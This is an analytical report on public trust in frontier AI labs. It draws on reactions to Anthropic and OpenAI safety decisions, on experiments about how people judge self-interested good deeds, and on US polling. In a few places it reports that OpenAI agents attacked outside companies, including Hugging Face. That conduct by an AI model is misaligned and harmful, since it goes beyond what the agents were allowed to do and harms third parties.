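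Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked the proposed law. He complained that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who would control it. He also said that regulating labs that have many lawyers would let those labs write the rules. He called the result "Skynet with a press office", referring to the hostile AI in the Terminator films. Hot Air (2026), a conservative site, argued that Anthropic wanted its allies in the safety movement to audit everyone else. It also quoted a post by someone who thought Anthropic had missed its schedule and then presented the delay as "heroic moral restraint".

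Tech Trenches made the more careful objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. The newsletter also found that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company said it had recently chosen to put off pretraining for more than a month to guard against theft of the model's weights.

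The prospectus helps Anthropic answer the charge that it missed its schedule. The company gave its explanation before November began, in a document where a false statement could lead to lawsuits, and Tech Trenches accepts that something did change. But the security work is weak evidence of motive, because theft would destroy much of what shareholders had paid for, and a lab that cared only about money would also have wanted better security. The alignment work and the halt to general releases are stronger evidence because they are harder to explain as protection of company property, although Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier.

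Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day, and both sides could look to it for support. Investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss. But index funds had to buy Anthropic shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes, and nobody can separate the effect of that buying from investors' reaction to the delay.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judges the measures one at a time. He supports Amodei's view that federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. He doubts that the tests and risk reports would constrain a lab that wanted to evade them. He also thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic also asks for more than it does alone on the waiting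 period. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, at least four times the wait Anthropic has accepted for itself.

### The decision or the decider

| Decision | Cost to the decider | A suspicious reading | A sympathetic reading | Fact that bears on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Reputation | City AM: keeping up with OpenAI | GovAI: honesty about constraints | Anthropic later delayed a model alone |
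| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Contracts and a damaging label | Trump: a "woke" company | Staff of rival labs: the dangers are real | The threat came before the refusal |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | Months of general sales | Altman: marketing | Amodei: time for defenders | OpenAI restricted a tool of its own |
| Government suspends Fable 5 | Consistency with its own policy | Ball: perhaps a wish to dominate | Ball: understandable alarm | It published no explanation that Ball could find |
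| OpenAI pauses training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Delay and unknown lost sales | Rolfes: appeal to investors | Altman: a shocking breach | Its agents had attacked outside companies |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Hot Air: regulatory capture | Mowshowitz: useful but weak steps | The prospectus had disclosed the delay |

Much of the suspicion was directed at whoever made the decision. Hot Air's argument about who funds whom would apply to almost any safety measure that Anthropic proposed, and Ball thinks officials judged the release of Fable by their quarrel with the company. Wilcox objected both to Anthropic's warnings and to its loosening of a safety policy. Both complaints can be true, because a company can exaggerate a danger and also neglect it, but it is hard to tell what Anthropic could have done to improve his opinion.

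Only a few people commented on comparable decisions by different labs. Altman was the least consistent, since he called Anthropic's restriction marketing and then restricted a product himself. Whether the Pentagon was consistent depends on whether its contract with OpenAI really contained the limits it had refused from Anthropic. The case that Sacks was inconsistent is weaker than it first appears. He mocked Anthropic for holding back a model and praised OpenAI for releasing one, but someone who favours open release would judge those decisions differently whichever company had made them. His verdict on OpenAI's restricted tool would be a fair test.

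Rolfes and Kokotajlo each held both labs to the same standard and distrusted both, though their reasons were nearly opposite. Mowshowitz praised both labs for inviting evaluators in and criticised both for limiting what the evaluators could see. None of the three runs a competing lab or holds government office, which may make it easier to be consistent. All three are also quoted by journalists or write about AI for a living, so their judgements are weak evidence of how an ordinary reader would judge the same decisions.

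## What do experiments show about suspected motives and trust?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people judge motives, but mostly by asking them about politicians, charities and tobacco companies. No published experiment seems to have shown people the same decision by a frontier lab while varying the lab's stated reason or participants' reason to doubt it. Hoes and Gilardi, like Trippenbach and colleagues, varied what a message said about AI but not who gained from saying it. Predictions of how people will react to a lab's safety decision therefore have to rely on research about other kinds of speakers and companies.

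### Speaking against one's own interest

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people a newspaper interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued for stronger or weaker courts. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him, but he was about as persuasive as a respected official when he argued for stronger ones.

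A chief executive who warns about his own product resembles the criminal who wants stronger courts only if the audience believes that the warning could hurt his business. If listeners think that alarm attracts investors, they will see the warning as serving his interests, and the experiment predicts that he will persuade almost nobody.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons for discounting a speaker in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). A speaker has a knowledge bias if his background has given him a one-sided view of the facts. He has a reporting bias if he knows the facts but has a reason not to state them honestly. Participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment, after learning something about his background or his audience that led them to expect either this speech or a pro-business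 one. The speech persuaded them more when it contradicted their expectations. Participants also doubted the politician's sincerity if he told an audience what it wanted to hear, but not if he said what his background would suggest.

People suspect AI labs of both reporting bias and knowledge bias. Sacks accused Anthropic of reporting bias when he said it was frightening the public to get the rules it wanted. Someone who thinks safety researchers have spent too long talking to each other suspects knowledge bias. Coxon's statement that executives admit their fears in private is some evidence against reporting bias but not against knowledge bias, because people with a one-sided view of the facts are also sincere in private.

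### When a good deed backfires

People usually take a good deed as a sign of good character. In *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations*, Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006) tested when they don't. In the first experiment, 128 students rated an invented Belgian cigarette maker called Zenet on a scale from 1 to 7. A control group read only a description of the company. The others also learned that it gave money either to cancer charities, a cause closely tied to the harm cigarettes do, or to environmental charities. They learned this from the company's own advertisement or from an independent rating organisation.

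The second experiment repeated the design with 124 students and a real company, Exxon, which the researchers described as the worst polluter in its industry. This time, the charities related to the company's harm were environmental ones, and the independent source was a newspaper article.

| What participants learned | Rating of Zenet | Rating of Exxon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about donations | 3.27 | 3.24 |
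| Donation to a cause tied to its harm, from its own advertisement | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| The same donation, from an independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Donation to an unrelated cause, from its own advertisement | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| The same donation, from an independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

A company that advertised its gifts to the cause it was harming did worse than if it had given nothing. If the groups were of equal size, the damage was about 0.8 standard deviations for Zenet and 1.5 for Exxon, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Groups of about 25 students often produce exaggerated effects, and Yoon and colleagues say they deliberately used strong versions of each condition, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

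Participants in every condition were almost certain that the company wanted to improve its image, rating this motive above 6.5 out of 7 on average. Some donations still helped the company, though, and opinions varied on whether it also cared about the cause. Perceived sincerity accounted for between a third and a half of the source's effect. But participants rated the company before they rated its motives, so some may have called it insincere because they already disliked it.

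A third experiment, with 139 students, tested whether a costly donation could overcome the suspicion. Zenet again advertised its support for cancer charities. When it gave $18.3 million and spent $2.1 million advertising the gift, its rating rose from 3.27 to 4.17. When the researchers reversed the two sums, the rating fell to 1.63. The rating of a company that made nicotine patches also fell, from 5.65 to 4.21, when it spent more on the advertising than on the donation. These results fit the signalling model and suggest that people compare the cost of a good deed with the effort spent on publicising it.

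Safety work by a frontier lab has the features that hurt Zenet most, since it concerns harm that the lab's own product might do and the public usually hears of it from the lab. Yoon and colleagues thought that Zenet's gifts aroused suspicion partly because a company that really cared about cancer would change its business, and Zenet kept selling cigarettes. A lab that withholds a model does change its business, at least for a while, so it should arouse less suspicion. A lab is more like Zenet when it funds safety research or publishes an essay but still releases its next model on schedule.

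### Admitting the benefit

If people assume that a company gains from its good deeds, the company might do better to acknowledge the gain. Forehand and Grier (2003), in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, varied how obvious the benefit to a company was and which motive the company stated publicly. People rated the company lowest when the benefit was obvious and it claimed to be acting purely for the public. Acknowledging the benefit prevented much of the drop in ratings. The effect was strongest among participants who had to think about the company's reasons before they rated it.

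MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* adds that the research surveyed 160 students at a university on the American West Coast, and that not all of them were sensitive to what the firm left out. Grier told the magazine that "the perception of deception" makes people sceptical, rather than the good deed itself.

When Anthropic restricted Mythos, it could have said that the restriction protected networks and brought the company closer to valuable customers. Based on Forehand and Grier's evidence, that would probably have hurt Anthropic less than leaving Altman to point out the marketing value. A lab that did this would still be taking a risk, since critics could quote the admission for years without the part about protecting networks.

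### Less credit than for doing nothing

Newman and Cain (2014) found cases in which people condemn a mixture of generosity and self-interest more than self-interest alone. *Tainted Altruism* opens with the example of Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. After the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, the company collapsed. Pallotta said that donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

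Their first experiment, with 162 adults, described a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace because he wanted to win her affection. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter and another that she worked at a coffee shop. On a 9-point scale, participants rated the man's morality at 4.75 when he volunteered at the shelter and 5.62 when he volunteered at the coffee shop, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. A third group, which read both stories, gave the two men almost the same moral rating and thought that helping at the shelter did more good.

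In the second experiment, 93 people chose between a for-profit fundraiser and a rival who charged a small flat fee. Those who imagined running a charity would give up an average of $173,000 in funds raised to avoid hiring the for-profit fundraiser. Those who imagined raising money for a corporation on the same terms would give up $59,000.

Newman and Cain think the effect comes from the comparison people make. When someone gives to charity for selfish reasons, people compare this with a purely generous gift, and the giver looks bad. An ordinary selfish act doesn't make people think about what the person could have given to charity. Newman and Cain tested this on 145 people with a story about a shop owner who wanted more customers. The owner scored 5.70 if he donated millions to charity for this purpose and 6.34 if he spent the money on advertising. When the story reminded participants of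 the other option, the order reversed, to 6.53 for the donation and 5.49 for the advertising.

The first of those two differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it was worth testing again. In *Tainted altruism*, Alcala and colleagues (2022) registered their plan in advance and repeated the fundraiser and shop-owner experiments with 501 people chosen to resemble the American population. They confirmed the original results "in considerable detail".

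The fourth experiment used a real company, the clothing firm Gap, which had promised half the profits from its (RED) products to fight AIDS and malaria. Each of 206 people read one of four descriptions of the firm. Those who learned about the donation rated Gap's morality at 7.12, against 5.86 in a control group that read nothing about the campaign. Pointing out that Gap kept the other half of the profits lowered the rating to 5.93, and adding a reminder that Gap did not have to give anything raised it again to 6.91. Mentioning the profit therefore removed nearly all of the increase in Gap's rating, but did not push it below the control group's. The idea in the paper's title, that doing some good is worse than doing none, fits the earlier experiments better than this one.

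The Gap study seems to contradict Forehand and Grier's, since mentioning the company's gain hurt it in the Gap study and helped in theirs. This is probably because readers in the Gap study had not been thinking about the company's profit until a sentence drew attention to it. In Forehand and Grier's worst condition, the benefit was already obvious, so admitting it told readers nothing new and made the firm look more honest. Frontier labs are closer to Forehand and Grier's case, at least among people who have heard the charge that the labs' warnings are marketing.

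The experiments also help to explain why a lab that gains something from restraint can attract more anger than one that shows none. Withholding a model prompts people to compare the decision with what a selfless company would have done, whereas releasing a similar model without comment does not. People who thought about the two labs side by side might judge them differently, as the participants who read about both volunteers did. But it was the experimenters who reminded participants that Gap had a choice. If a lab itself pointed out that nobody had forced it to be careful, it might sound like Zenet praising its own donations.

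### Motives across the party line

In politics, people's judgements of motives are also biased by whose side the actor is on. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges tested this in five studies of 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians, reported in *Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict* (2014). Participants tended to say that their own group fought more out of love for its members than hatred of its opponents, and that the other group fought more out of hatred. The bias shrank in the final study, when the researchers offered Americans money for judging the other party's motives accurately, so at least some participants could evidently judge more fairly when they had a reason to.

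*The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025) reports two survey studies of Republicans and Democrats, one of which followed them over time. People who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives, but did not think better of their own party's. The researchers measured the feeling of threat rather than creating it, so the results do not show that threat causes harsher judgements, and hostile judgements could also make people feel threatened.

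Neither paper includes questions about companies, and critics of the labs usually accuse them of greed or vanity, not hatred. The results apply more directly if people come to see a lab as belonging to the other party. Trump encouraged this view when he called Anthropic a "radical left" company. A conservative who accepted the label would have a partisan reason to think the worst of Anthropic's motives, in addition to any doubts about its business interests.

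Floyd Zhang's *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2023) tested how a journal's political endorsement affects trust in the journal and in scientists. *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in October 2020, largely because of Trump's record on science and the pandemic. The following summer, Zhang told some of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and gave the rest unrelated information about the journal. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, trusted scientists in general less, and were much less likely to ask for the journal's articles on how well vaccines worked. Among Biden supporters, trust rose only slightly, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

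*Nature* defended its decision in an editorial that year, arguing that it should speak up when a candidate threatens science. One experiment cannot settle whether that duty outweighs the loss of trust. Zhang's result matters for AI because distrust spread from a political statement to medical information that did not depend on it. Something similar could happen when Anthropic funds a political network and then publishes a test result. The loss would probably be smaller, because few people ever thought of a frontier lab as neutral. Third-party evaluators have more to lose, since their value depends on a reputation for neutrality.

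### AI scientists before the "hoax" posts

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than any of these studies to showing how Americans see the people who build AI. In its national survey, 1,555 adults in February 2024 and 1,716 a year later rated AI scientists and scientists in general on 13 statements. In November 2023, 1,538 adults had answered the same questions about climate scientists. Each answer was on a scale of 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable.

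| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all statements | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

AI scientists were rated worse overall than climate scientists and scientists in general. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to prudence, especially the belief that AI research has unintended consequences. AI scientists did get their lowest score on that statement. But the gap between them and climate scientists was almost as large on trustworthiness, and the gap between them and scientists in general was larger on trustworthiness than on unintended consequences. The other two statements about prudence hardly separated AI scientists from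 scientists in general. The public's doubts therefore seem to go beyond a fear of accidents. They also concern character much more than skill, so AI scientists lose little on the ability part of the three-part model of trust.

Liberals rated all three groups more favourably than conservatives did, but the difference for AI was small, down from 0.48 the year before. Political ideology explained 2 percent of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 31 percent for climate scientists. It predicted support for federal funding of climate research and of science in general, but not of AI research. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports Walter's conclusion that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

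The caution was sensible because the last round of the survey took place in the same month as Vance's speech in Paris and 19 months before Trump called the warnings a hoax. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and still found that AI was not a polarised issue. However, Democrats and Republicans differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind, and a dispute about AI scientists could draw on that existing disagreement.

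Respondents may also have taken "AI scientists" to mean university researchers, engineers at a lab or the lab's chief executive, and people who distrust Amodei may still trust a professor of computer science. The survey shows that the public doubted the field as a whole before party leaders had told them much about it, but not which motives people suspected.

### The dial tests of summer 2026

Engagious, an American firm that tests messages, came closest to observing how people react to warnings from the labs' own leaders. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, held separately for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each sentence.

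The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies that build the technology, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, more details came out about the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. What had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

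Walster and her colleagues might have expected the first script to do better, because in it the men who sell AI were warning against it. Conservatives may have thought the warnings served the executives' interests, or may simply have disliked the executives. Engagious does not say which. Listeners could believe the second script without trusting any executive, particularly as its story reflects badly on OpenAI.

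The dial tests were not a controlled experiment, because the firm changed several parts of the script at once. It replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The published summary does not give the number of participants, report any scores or name a sponsor. It calls the script in favour of faster AI development the "opposition" script, which suggests that the work was meant to help the campaign for safety rules. A client with that aim would welcome the finding that it had a "compelling narrative".

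Some findings are less convenient for such a client. Conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Participants were sceptical of warnings from AI's makers, but they also disbelieved many of the promises in the opposition script, such as much better health and longer lives.

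### From cigarettes to frontier models

The consumer experiments show the direction of people's reactions more reliably than their strength. Most participants in the studies of companies with self-serving motives were students, who read a few paragraphs about a firm they had often never heard of and rated it minutes later. A voter who reads about an Anthropic announcement may already have an opinion of the company, will hear rivals and politicians dispute its explanation, and may not remember the announcement a month later. Existing opinions probably weaken the effect of any single announcement, but repeated accusations could strengthen it.

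Yoon and colleagues asked whether people liked a tobacco company, and Newman and Cain asked whether people thought a shop owner was moral. Neither study measured whether people believed a claim about danger. The older studies of speakers do measure belief, but their speakers argued about courts and pollution, which participants already knew something about. Few people can judge for themselves whether an AI model could break into a power grid, so they may rely more on what they think of the lab. If so, suspected motives would matter more for AI than they did in those experiments.

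Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could describe the same withheld model to several thousand people and randomly vary three details: whether the lab admits a commercial benefit, how much revenue it gives up, and whether the news comes from the lab or an outside evaluator. They could then ask separately how much people trust the lab and how dangerous they think the model is. Half the participants could read about Anthropic and half about OpenAI or an invented company. This would show how much people were reacting to the decision and how much to the company's name.

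## Has trust in AI companies split along party lines?

What people already think of a lab affects how they interpret its announcements, and their opinion of it may now depend on their party. The best evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, which asked the same two questions in 2024 and in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the second survey, which had 5,119 respondents. Pew groups independents who lean towards a party with that party's members.

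| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |

Overall distrust of AI companies barely changed between 2024 and 2026, but Republicans became less distrustful and Democrats more so, by almost the same amount. The gap between the parties grew from one point to 12. Most Republicans still lacked confidence in the companies, so the parties differ in how much they distrust them.

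Opinion of the government changed more. Republicans had been 16 points more distrustful of it than Democrats and are now 13 points less distrustful. Distrust rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans, so it also rose overall.

### The change of president

Joe Biden was president in 2024, and Donald Trump was president in 2026. Americans have long trusted the federal government more when their own party holds the presidency, so a reversal like this would probably have happened even without any public debate about AI.

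The timing supports that explanation. In a Pew survey from March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats (The Next Web, 2026). Trump had been in office for about two months, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had not yet begun. Pew asked about trust in "the U.S.", so these percentages are not comparable with those in the table, but Republicans had already become the more trusting party.

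A new president gives voters less reason to change their minds about private companies. Trump's enthusiasm for the industry may have reassured Republicans and put off Democrats. People who trust the regulator may also expect it to restrain the companies. Both explanations fit Pew's figures, but two surveys about 18 months apart cannot separate them from other developments in that period, including layoffs, the fight over data centres and a rise in chatbot use from a third of adults to about half.

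Democrats' trust in AI companies began to fall only nine months after Trump took office, which makes it less likely that his return turned them against the companies. Each month, the polling company Morning Consult asks Americans whether they trust each of ten AI brands to do the right thing, and subtracts the share who distrust a brand from the share who trust it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) shows that this net trust peaked among Democrats at just over 12 points in October 2025 and had fallen to 7.4 by April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed close to 18.

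Laughlin points to the news of late 2025, when large technology companies blamed layoffs on AI and chatbots were involved in several mental-health and privacy scandals. That would explain the timing of the fall, but Republicans heard the same news and their trust held up. Perhaps the news reduced trust more among people who already doubted that the government would deal with such problems. The size of the fall is uncertain, because another part of the same report gives a figure of 10.9 for Democrats in March and April combined.

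Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 35 percent of Republicans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 41 percent a year earlier. They were still the most trusting political group, but their trust fell the most. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, so Republicans' trust in AI companies such as OpenAI could have risen while their trust in businesses generally fell.

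Party membership can change too. If some Republicans who distrusted AI companies stopped calling themselves Republicans between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who distrust those companies would fall even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. Researchers can check for this by interviewing the same people twice and comparing each person's answers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with 1,241 adults between early spring and summer 2026. Opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points whether the researchers compared the two full samples or each person's two answers, so people had changed their minds. The survey did not ask about trust in AI companies, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of Pew's result.

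The Annenberg survey suggests that the parties differ less about the technology than about the institutions in charge of it. In June and July, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. That five-point gap is less than half of either gap Pew found, although the questions differ.

People can also be confident in a company without believing its warnings. A Republican may be confident that OpenAI will develop AI responsibly because he thinks the danger is small, and would then find a warning from Sam Altman puzzling or suspicious. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2023 survey, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. Republicans' greater trust in the labs is therefore compatible with the results of Engagious's focus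 groups, in which conservatives were unmoved by lab heads' warnings of catastrophe.

### OpenAI's gap and Anthropic's

The partisan gap in opinion varies from company to company. Each year the polling firm Harris and the news site Axios rank the reputations of the 100 companies most on Americans' minds. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic had a gap of 1 point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

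Many of the people who rated Anthropic did so before its dispute with the Pentagon became national news. The ranking came out in May, but the ratings were collected from 13 February to 3 March (Axios, 2026), and Hegseth did not issue his ultimatum until the last week of February. This timing makes it less likely that the dispute won over Democrats who dislike the rest of the industry.

*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes a poll of 1,976 American adults taken on 25 February. More than half (56 percent) had heard little or nothing about the dispute involving Anthropic. Among Republicans who had heard of it, 44 percent thought that penalising Anthropic was necessary for national security and 39 percent called it government overreach.

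Two weeks later the parties were much further apart. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. Democrats sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78 percent to 4, and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 to 14. The two polls are hard to compare, because ITIF put this question only to people who knew about the dispute, while Change Research described the dispute to everyone. Its description also named Hegseth, and by then Trump had publicly attacked the company, so Republicans who had no opinion about autonomous weapons could still tell which side their party was on.

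If that quarrel had shaped the Harris ratings, Anthropic should have been clearly more popular with Democrats. The quarrel may still have had an effect if Republicans used to rate Anthropic higher than Democrats did, as they did OpenAI, and it cancelled out that lead. This is a guess, because Axios gives no earlier score for Anthropic. John Gerzema, who runs Harris, told Axios that every AI firm except Anthropic had "shifted to the right", which also assumes a starting point for Anthropic that Axios does not give.

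Another possible explanation is that people know some companies better than others. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, surveyed 2,187 registered voters in mid-March. Far fewer had heard of Anthropic than of OpenAI, even after the Pentagon dispute had been in the news for weeks. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found a similar gap in familiarity with the two companies' products.

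| | OpenAI or ChatGPT | Anthropic or Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard of the company (Alvarez and colleagues, March) | 74% | 47% |
| Have heard of its product (Verasight, June) | 90% | 51% |
| Ever use its product (Gottfried and colleagues, February) | 44% | 6% |
| Have no opinion on whether to trust the company (Laughlin, March and April) | 44% | 73% |

Harris lets people rate a company only if they say they are at least somewhat familiar with it. The group that can rate Anthropic is smaller and less typical of the public than the large group that can rate OpenAI. Men were about 12 points more likely than women to have heard of Anthropic, people with a postgraduate degree 26 points more likely than those who had not gone beyond high school, and Democrats 20 points more likely than Republicans. The Republicans who could rate Anthropic in February may have included many programmers who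 used Claude at work and judged it as a tool. If so, the partisan gap in Anthropic's ratings should widen as other Republicans learn about the company, especially if they do so from Trump.

Selection may also have raised Anthropic's rank. In Laughlin's figures, 17 percent of adults trust Anthropic and 9 percent distrust it, compared with 32 and 23 percent for OpenAI. Among people with an opinion, 65 percent trust Anthropic and 58 percent trust OpenAI, a smaller difference than their places in the Harris ranking suggest.

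Chance is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two companies. About 325 people rated each company, perhaps 130 of them from each party. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, which is a guess, the margin of error on a partisan gap is about 5 points. OpenAI's gap would then be between 7 and 17 points, and Anthropic's between 6 points in one direction and 4 in the other. The gaps probably differed, but Anthropic may have had a modest one that the poll missed.

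A small partisan gap is also normal for a company with a good reputation. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) puts the average gap for the ten highest-rated companies at 2.3 points, partly because a company that one party dislikes cannot easily get a high average score. Anthropic's gap therefore looks less unusual among admired companies, but this doesn't explain why people admired Anthropic.

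Familiarity and the early date of the ratings together explain the contrast better than the Pentagon dispute does. They also suggest that Anthropic's 1-point gap will not last. The Harris Poll (2026) warns that AI may come to affect corporate reputations as diversity programmes did a few years ago, with companies unable to stay neutral. Harris sells reputation research to companies that would worry about this, and a change over two years is weak evidence for such a sweeping comparison.

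### Distrust that both parties share

The partisan gap is small compared with the general level of distrust. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Only 3 percent had a lot. If the parties are roughly equal in size, a majority of each, or very nearly a majority, must have little or no trust in these leaders.

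Pew asked about AI companies in February, while Quinnipiac asked about their leaders, so the 15-point gap between Pew's figure and Quinnipiac's 74 percent does not mean that distrust has risen by that much. People often think worse of a boss than of a product. When Morning Consult asks about brands, slightly more people express trust than distrust, mostly because 58 percent on average have no opinion. But in Morning Consult's May survey of 1,048 adults, only 12 percent agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy.

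The public distrusts individual AI leaders just as much. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports a poll in which about 75 percent distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, about as many distrusted Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, and 65 percent distrusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Yet Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports that in April half of Americans were not familiar with Amodei and only 13 percent had an unfavourable opinion of him. He became better known over the summer, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. Many people who say they distrust him are probably expressing their opinion of AI executives in general. A lab that hopes to earn trust through its record therefore has to overcome an opinion that many people formed without knowing that record.

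Trust in AI companies differs more by income and age than by party. In Laughlin's figures for March and April, net trust in AI brands was 18.8 among Republicans, 10.9 among Democrats and 5.9 among independents. It was 23.7 among people earning more than $100,000 a year and 7.8 among those earning less than $50,000, a gap twice as large as the one between Republicans and Democrats. Generation Z, the youngest adults, scored 4.1 and millennials 17.7. Rural residents and people without a college degree tend to vote Republican, but they were among the least trusting groups. Trust in AI companies may therefore be lower among core Republican voters than the party's average suggests.

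### Other countries

Morning Consult surveys trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. Net trust was 80.4 in Nigeria and 72.5 in India, but only 21.8 in Germany and 19.9 in France. The United States ranked 21st at 18.0, above Britain (11.2), Australia (6.7) and Canada (3.0). Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust rose in most countries with a reported change, but fell slightly in the United States and Canada and by 6.5 points in Australia.

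Online polls in poorer countries tend to reach people who are more educated and have better internet access, so the very high scores there probably overstate trust in the whole population. Comparisons with other rich countries are more reliable. Canadians and Australians distrust ChatGPT more than Americans do, although neither country has had a partisan fight over AI safety on the American scale. American party politics is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of low trust. It may still affect who distrusts the companies most, but the foreign figures can't be used to check this because Morning Consult breaks them down by age and sex, not by party.

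Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people's trust in their own governments to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia and lower in North America and Europe.

### What people think the companies want

No published poll seems to have asked Americans why the leaders of AI companies issue warnings. Pollsters typically ask about general trust instead, as in YouGov's 13 November question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). Someone who calls Sam Altman untrustworthy "in general" may think he exaggerates the danger of AI, hides it or cannot control it.

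Morning Consult's survey in May gave people a list of statements about American AI companies and recorded which ones they agreed with. Thirty-one percent agreed that the companies put profit before the public good, and 13 percent agreed that they are sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do. The rest did not necessarily disagree, since no statement on the list drew more than 39 percent agreement. Only 20 percent agreed with a statement on the same list that there was a real risk of AI ending human civilisation, but when Quinnipiac asked people directly in September, 73 percent said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The comparison between 31 and 13 percent is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

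Thirty-three percent of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about the risks of AI. David Sacks and Trump accuse the labs of the opposite, inventing or exaggerating the danger. Morning Consult did not offer that charge as an option, so the poll does not show which suspicion is more common. But the claim that labs exaggerate the danger, which dominates the argument among politicians and investors, may be less familiar to the public than the older complaint that companies hide the harm they do.

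CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May why AI companies encourage people to use AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and make everyday tasks easier. Many people must therefore have attributed both selfish and generous motives to the same companies, like the students who rated Zenet's and Exxon's donations. The question didn't cover companies' warnings about AI. Someone who thinks a company wants power could read a warning from it as an honest exception or as another way of getting power.

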